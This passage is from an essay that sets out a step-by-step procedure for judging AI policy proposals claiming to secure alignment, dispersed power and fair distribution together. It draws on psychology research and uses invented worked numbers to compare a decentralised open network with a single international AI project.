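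Results varied a lot around these averages. The passages changed the intended rating in only half of the cases. In those cases, the other rating moved as predicted 45 percent of the time, stayed the same 31 percent of the time and moved the opposite way 23 percent of the time. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, a replication with two larger studies, again found a strong negative relationship between judged risks and benefits, but did not find every expected effect.

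These experiments tested students' views of technologies, so we can't use them to estimate how large the effect would be for AI policies. But they suggest that a reader who learns that an open network would stop any company from dominating AI may start to think the network is safer, despite learning nothing about whether people could correct a misaligned system.

### Doubting a tool because it has several uses

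*The Dilution Model* (Zhang, Fishbach and Kruglanski, 2007) found the opposite bias. People thought the same activity or tool was less effective for its original goal when it also served another. In one experiment, people who had tried the laser pointer built into a pen were less likely to choose that pen when they only needed to write. The explanation is that each extra goal weakens the mental link between a tool and each of its uses.

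By this account, adding distribution to a proposal's list of benefits could make people doubt that the proposal would make AI safe. That doubt would be no better founded than the trust in the Oregon experiment, because adding a laser to a pen doesn't make it write worse. Multiple uses are a good reason for doubt only when they actually conflict.

People can doubt an option that serves several goals and still want it. *Temptations as Multifinal Means* studied people with very restrictive goals, such as a strict diet. For them, a forbidden treat offers both pleasure and a feeling of freedom. In two studies, people valued these temptations more than alternatives that served a single goal, but thought they were less useful for reaching that goal. A bundled proposal could similarly be popular with people who don't expect it to do any one job especially well.

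*The Quest for Multifinality in Goal Pursuit* (Köpetz, 2007) proposes that people with conflicting goals avoid choosing between them by concentrating on options that serve them all, and so consider fewer ways of achieving any one goal. A government looking for one answer to alignment, power and distribution might never examine the best safety measure, because it does nothing for incomes.

Neither a favorable impression of a bundle nor a general suspicion of panaceas is good evidence about whether it works. One precaution is to have different people assess each goal without seeing one another's scores. The procedure below separates the questions further, and each step guards against a particular mistake.

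### 1. Write the proposal as three claims

A convincing argument for one benefit can make the others seem convincing too, so each goal needs its own sentence, with a cause and a result that someone could check. For example, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes*, argue that a surcharge on the use of AI models could effectively reduce the economic risks of AGI. The risks they list are that governments lose tax revenue, living standards fall and citizens lose power. Written separately, the claims might be:

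- The surcharge would replace the revenue that governments lose.
- Governments would spend the money in ways that protect living standards.
- Citizens would keep their influence over governments and AI companies.

The tax directly affects only revenue, and living standards also depend on how later governments spend it. The claim about citizens' influence needs a separate argument, because a government that relied on revenue from AI sales might have less reason to listen to its citizens. None of the claims concerns alignment, so the tax should not be judged on that goal.

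### 2. Settle whether it should help, be best or be enough

Supporters may claim that a proposal is enough to solve a problem but, when challenged, defend only the claim that it would help. Writing down the strength of each claim before looking at the evidence prevents this.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) illustrates the difference. In its model, companies replace more workers than is good even for the companies, because people who lose their jobs buy less from all of them. A tax on automation fully corrects this, retraining and giving workers shares partly correct it, and a universal basic income doesn't correct it. If the model is right, a basic income is not enough to prevent excessive automation and doesn't even help with it. But it still supports people who lose their jobs, so the claim that it helps with distribution can still be true.

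The paper notes that its comparison leaves out political feasibility, labour market distortions and other factors. The automation tax is therefore enough to solve one narrowly defined problem, but it may not be the best policy overall.

### 3. Assume that two goals are met and check the remaining one

One way to test a bundled claim is to take each goal, assume the others are already met, and check whether the proposal still helps. This exposes benefits that really come from something else. If AI systems already do what their owners want and nobody can dominate anyone else, the Sanders fund still pays every American a dividend, so its claim about distribution passes this test. But if the problems of power and distribution are already solved, the fund gives researchers no new way to align AI.

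The same question helps with estimating the chance of complete success, which is:

P(alignment) × P(dispersed power, given alignment) × P(fair distribution, given both)

Multiplying invented chances of 60, 70 and 50 percent gives 21 percent. A supporter might reasonably think each goal is at least as likely as not to be achieved, even though the chance of achieving all three is only about one in five.

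Another useful test is to assume that the other two goals have failed and check whether the benefit survives. A dividend fails this test if a dictator can stop it. A benefit that fails may still be real, but the proposal needs something else to protect it.

### 4. Compare it with the best dedicated measure for each goal

People who look only at options that serve every goal can miss better options for each goal. *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* gives the example of a coach who wants a fast relay team and so should measure running speed, not throwing distance. If public ownership is supposed to make AI safer, we should compare it with measures designed for safety, such as an inspectorate that can stop a dangerous project.

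Lewis adds an exception for goals that are very hard to estimate directly, where an indirect measure may be more accurate. For example, nobody can observe how a future system will behave once it can overpower its overseers, so it may be more informative to ask whether outside experts can examine the system and whether the company has to act on what they find. The assessor still needs a reason to prefer that indirect measure to others.

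For a fair comparison, three dedicated measures should together require about as much money and political effort as the bundle. The assessor should also consider how they would work with ordinary officials and budgets, because comparing a real wealth fund with a tax that nobody evades would unfairly favor the tax.

A long list of rivals can also distort judgement. An inspectorate may seem less useful when listed with twenty other safety measures, even though they don't make it any weaker. Dugas (2014), in *Diluting Identity*, examines whether having more ways to reach a goal makes each one seem less useful. The research was about the groups people belong to, not policies, but it is a reason to compare a proposal with one or two strong alternatives for each goal instead of twenty.

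### 5. Find where the goals conflict, and who decides

A proposal that usually serves all three goals can still lead to decisions where those goals conflict. Its supporters should describe one such decision and say who would make it, what that person stands to gain, and who could overrule them. If they don't, the proposal leaves its hardest decisions to whoever is in charge.

An assessor should ask whose cooperation the decision requires, as well as who has the legal authority to make it. OpenAI's board found that legal authority was not enough when it dismissed Sam Altman.

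A debate that appears to be about something else can also be about who decides. Trammell and Ho argue that disputes over how to share income after AGI are mainly disputes over how much control citizens should have over capital, even when the participants don't say so. One of the options they compare is universal basic services, in which the government provides free necessities such as food and housing. These services could keep everyone comfortable, but the government would decide what people received.

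### 6. Look for signs of bias

Lewis uses statistics to argue that it would be surprising for one option to be best for several goals, and also considers why people so often believe that one is. In the essay's example, Oliver may love opera and have looked for reasons to call it best for human welfare too.

One sign of this is that someone keeps an old commitment whatever new considerations they accept. When people change their minds about something important, their views on closely related questions should usually change too. Lewis describes donors who become convinced that the far future is overwhelmingly important, and then conclude that the animal charity they already supported is also the best way to improve it. The pattern would be the same if someone favoured public ownership of AI companies to reduce inequality, later became worried about misaligned AI, and decided that public ownership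 was the best remedy for that too. Sanders later raised the idea of banning superintelligence, which is some evidence that he doesn't fit this pattern.

Another sign is that supporters stop comparing options early. According to Lewis, defenders of an old cause typically say that it has some benefits for the new goal, and that working on the new goal directly is very speculative. They rarely check whether the indirect benefits are even more speculative, or whether a different indirect approach would do better. A supporter of open weights might argue that outside researchers could find flaws in published models, and that the results of alignment research inside companies are uncertain. The supporter would still need to compare publication with other ways of letting outsiders study models, such as supervised access to closed ones.

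Lewis also suggests looking at the plan's details. If helping animals were valuable mainly because of its effects on the far future, donors should favour the animal charities with the largest such effects. Yet people often recommend the same charities as before. Similarly, if the main purpose of an AI wealth fund became stopping dangerous projects, its designers would have reason to choose commissioners with technical expertise and separate their budget from the companies' profits. Keeping every detail the same would suggest that the new purpose was an afterthought.

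None of this makes the claim false. Oliver could be biased and right, or he could know things about the opera that outsiders don't. Lewis proposes some ways to tell the difference:

- Are people who learned about the opera first more likely to think it best for human welfare than people who thought about human welfare first?
- Have insiders made better predictions than outsiders on related questions?
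- Do people with good judgement tend to move towards the position or away from it?

Accusing others of bias is usually unproductive, because they can easily return the accusation. Lewis recommends continuing to discuss the arguments while watching for the same signs in oneself, and admits to having made suspicious arguments for global poverty charities. Critics of bundled solutions should also check themselves. If a critic gives a new reason for rejecting a bundle each time its supporters answer the last one, the critic shows the same attachment to an old conclusion.

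### 7. Name the evidence that would change the verdict

Supporters find it harder to explain away a bad result if they chose the test in advance. Naam says he would change his mind if a single model posed a material risk of extinction. This condition would be more useful if he also described what evidence of such a risk he would accept.

Evidence is informative to the extent that it would be more likely if the claim were false than if it were true. Suppose someone is 70 percent confident that a decentralised network will stay ahead of breakaway copies of itself. They think there is a 10 percent chance that a copy overtakes the network in the next year if they are right, and a 50 percent chance if they are wrong. If a copy does overtake it, their confidence should fall to about 32 percent:

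(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 0.32

If no copy does within the year, their confidence should rise only to about 81 percent. That result is weaker evidence because it was fairly likely whether or not the claim is true.

A package can include points where people review the evidence before continuing. Anthropic has proposed a response to economic disruption in the United States with several tiers of policies. Each tier gives workers and the economy time to adapt, and everyone time to judge whether they need the next one. Review points work best for problems that appear gradually, such as rising unemployment. They would help much less if the first clear evidence of misalignment came from a system that people could no longer stop.

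### Scoring several criteria

To compare many proposals, an assessor can score each one on several criteria. *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), an essay published by the DeepMind Institute, evaluates eleven economic policies on four criteria: welfare and resilience, agency and democratic empowerment, durability across scenarios, and feasibility. Jacobs and Imas both work for Google DeepMind, which runs the institute, but according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026), the institute's essays present their writers' ideas and not Google's official view.

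Assessing welfare and agency separately keeps a generous income from hiding a loss of control. For example, a basic income and universal basic capital might do equally well on welfare but very differently on agency.

Durability means that a policy works in more than one possible future. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, who examine four scenarios for AI's effect on the economy, also argue that policies that are robust to different scenarios would be especially valuable. One way to choose such a policy is to minimise regret, which is how much worse it does than the best available option in the same scenario. With invented scores:

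| Policy | Mild disruption | Severe disruption | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 7 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 7 |

Policy B isn't the best in either scenario, but it is never more than 3 points behind the best policy. A DeepMind research paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, uses an automated method to assess 24 policies under different levels of disruption and recommends a "least regret" strategy. The strategy is built around a negative income tax, which pays people whose income is below a set level, and also includes targeted support for industry. Automation makes it practical to assess so many policies, but someone still has to decide what counts as a good result.

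These assessments cover economic policy, so a high score doesn't mean that a policy would make AI safer. Adding alignment as another criterion is easy, but combining it with the others is harder. The usual method multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose two proposals have these invented scores out of 10:

| Proposal | Alignment | Dispersed power | Distribution | Average |
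|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 9 | 9 | 6.33 |
| Y | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.00 |

With equal weights, X scores higher than Y even though it would almost certainly fail on alignment. An assessor might think a third of the weight is generous to alignment, but if the other two goals split the rest equally, Y scores higher only when alignment gets more than 37.5 percent.

Adding criteria can make the problem worse. If the assessor adds durability and feasibility and X scores 9 on both, its average across the five equally weighted criteria rises to 7.4. Splitting distribution into income and access has a similar effect, because it counts much the same success twice. This can happen unintentionally, just because economists have more ways to measure income than alignment.

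A safer method sets a minimum score for each goal first and uses weights only to compare the proposals that pass. With a minimum of 4, X would fail and Y would pass. Multiplying the scores instead of adding them also penalises X heavily. The cube root of 1 × 9 × 9 is about 4.3, compared with 6 for Y. But when there is a minimum, a small scoring error can decide whether a proposal fails at 3.9 or passes at 4.1. Assessors should therefore publish each score with its uncertainty and show which weights would change the winner.

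### An open network and an international project

The table applies the procedure to two nearly opposite proposals. A decentralised open network like Goertzel's would spread advanced AI as widely as possible, while a single international project like MAGIC would ban it everywhere except in one laboratory.

| Step | Decentralised open network | Single international project |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment claim | Many people can read the system's reasoning and correct it | Without rivals, researchers can put safety first |
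| Power claim | Nobody owns the network, and breakaway copies are weaker | States share control, so none can use the AI alone |
| Distribution claim | Anyone can take part; no plan for sharing income | Members promise to share the benefits |
| Strength of claim | The best bet against catastrophe, but not enough for safety | A large reduction in risk |
| If power and income are settled, is AI aligned? | Only if people can still understand a very capable system | Only if patient research succeeds |
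| If AI is aligned and income shared, is power dispersed? | Yes, unless large investors capture the votes | Only if members can overrule the managers |
| If AI is aligned and power dispersed, is income shared? | Access is shared, but income may not be | Among members, if they keep the promise |
| Strong dedicated rivals | Outside testing for safety; a tax-funded income for distribution | An inspection agency for safety; a separate treaty on income |
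| Where the goals conflict | A new ability helps both doctors and people making pathogens | Some members want to use a system that others consider unsafe |
| Who decides | Participants, by weighted vote; nobody can recall copies | Member governments, relying on the managers' advice |
| Check for bias | Would supporters choose this design if safety were their only goal? | Have supporters considered inspections without a shared laboratory? |
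| Evidence against it | A copy overtakes the network, or a few participants control most votes | Inspectors miss a secret project, or managers ignore a vote |

Neither proposal has its own mechanism for distributing income, so neither is enough to meet all three goals, even if everything else works as planned.

The strongest argument for the network is that it would disperse power, though votes are concentrated in existing token-governed organisations, which is a reason for caution. A small network could test Goertzel's reputation-weighted voting before anyone used the same rules to govern a powerful AI. The project is most convincing as a way to give researchers time, but states would have to agree to it first, and they failed to agree on the Baruch Plan.

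Both verdicts depend heavily on whether advanced AI will keep needing large data centres. If it will, inspectors can find secret projects, and a ban outside the shared laboratory is at least enforceable. If ordinary scattered machines are enough, the ban probably fails and the shared laboratory loses its main advantage. But that wouldn't make the network safe, because an attacker could use scattered machines too. Supporters of both proposals should want better evidence on this question, and they could agree now on what evidence would settle it.

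The procedure identifies what someone has to believe to prefer each proposal, but it doesn't show which is better. Someone who thinks tyranny is the greatest danger could still prefer the network, and someone who fears losing control to AI could still prefer the project. The procedure also suggests combinations, such as an international inspectorate that restricts a few dangerous abilities while leaving most AI open.

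### Where the procedure can mislead

Testing the parts of a package separately can make a good package look worthless. Suppose an agreement includes a shared laboratory, inspections and a treaty on income. Any one of these alone is worth nothing, any two together are worth 1, and all three are worth 10. An assessor who considers adding each measure on its own will find no reason to adopt any of them. Yet removing any one measure from the full agreement reduces its value by 9. Those three reductions add up to 27, nearly three times the value of the whole agreement, so there is no single correct figure for what each measure contributes.

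When supporters say that measures are complements, the assessor should consider each measure on its own and the full package without it. Supporters should also say which measure becomes more effective, so that others can check the claim.

An assessor who assumes that two goals are met in order to test a third can miss how the third helps achieve the other two. In the international project, the promise to share income looks optional once we assume that safety and shared control are settled. But poorer states might refuse to join without it, which would leave gaps in the ban on outside development. The Non-Proliferation Treaty included a similar bargain over peaceful nuclear technology. Before removing part of a package, an assessor should ask which parties agreed to the rest because of it.

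Small trials can mislead for the same reason. Anthropic warns in its economic proposal that a company that slows down alone gives up its market to those that don't. If one company slowed down and lost its customers, we would learn little about how a rule that applied to every company would work.

The procedure can also favour vague proposals over honest ones. Goertzel lists several ways his network could fail, so an assessor can fill in the table from his list. A proposal that never mentions who would control the system gives a critic less to quote. Blank answers should therefore count as unknown, and it is a serious weakness if a proposal leaves unknown who can stop a dangerous system.
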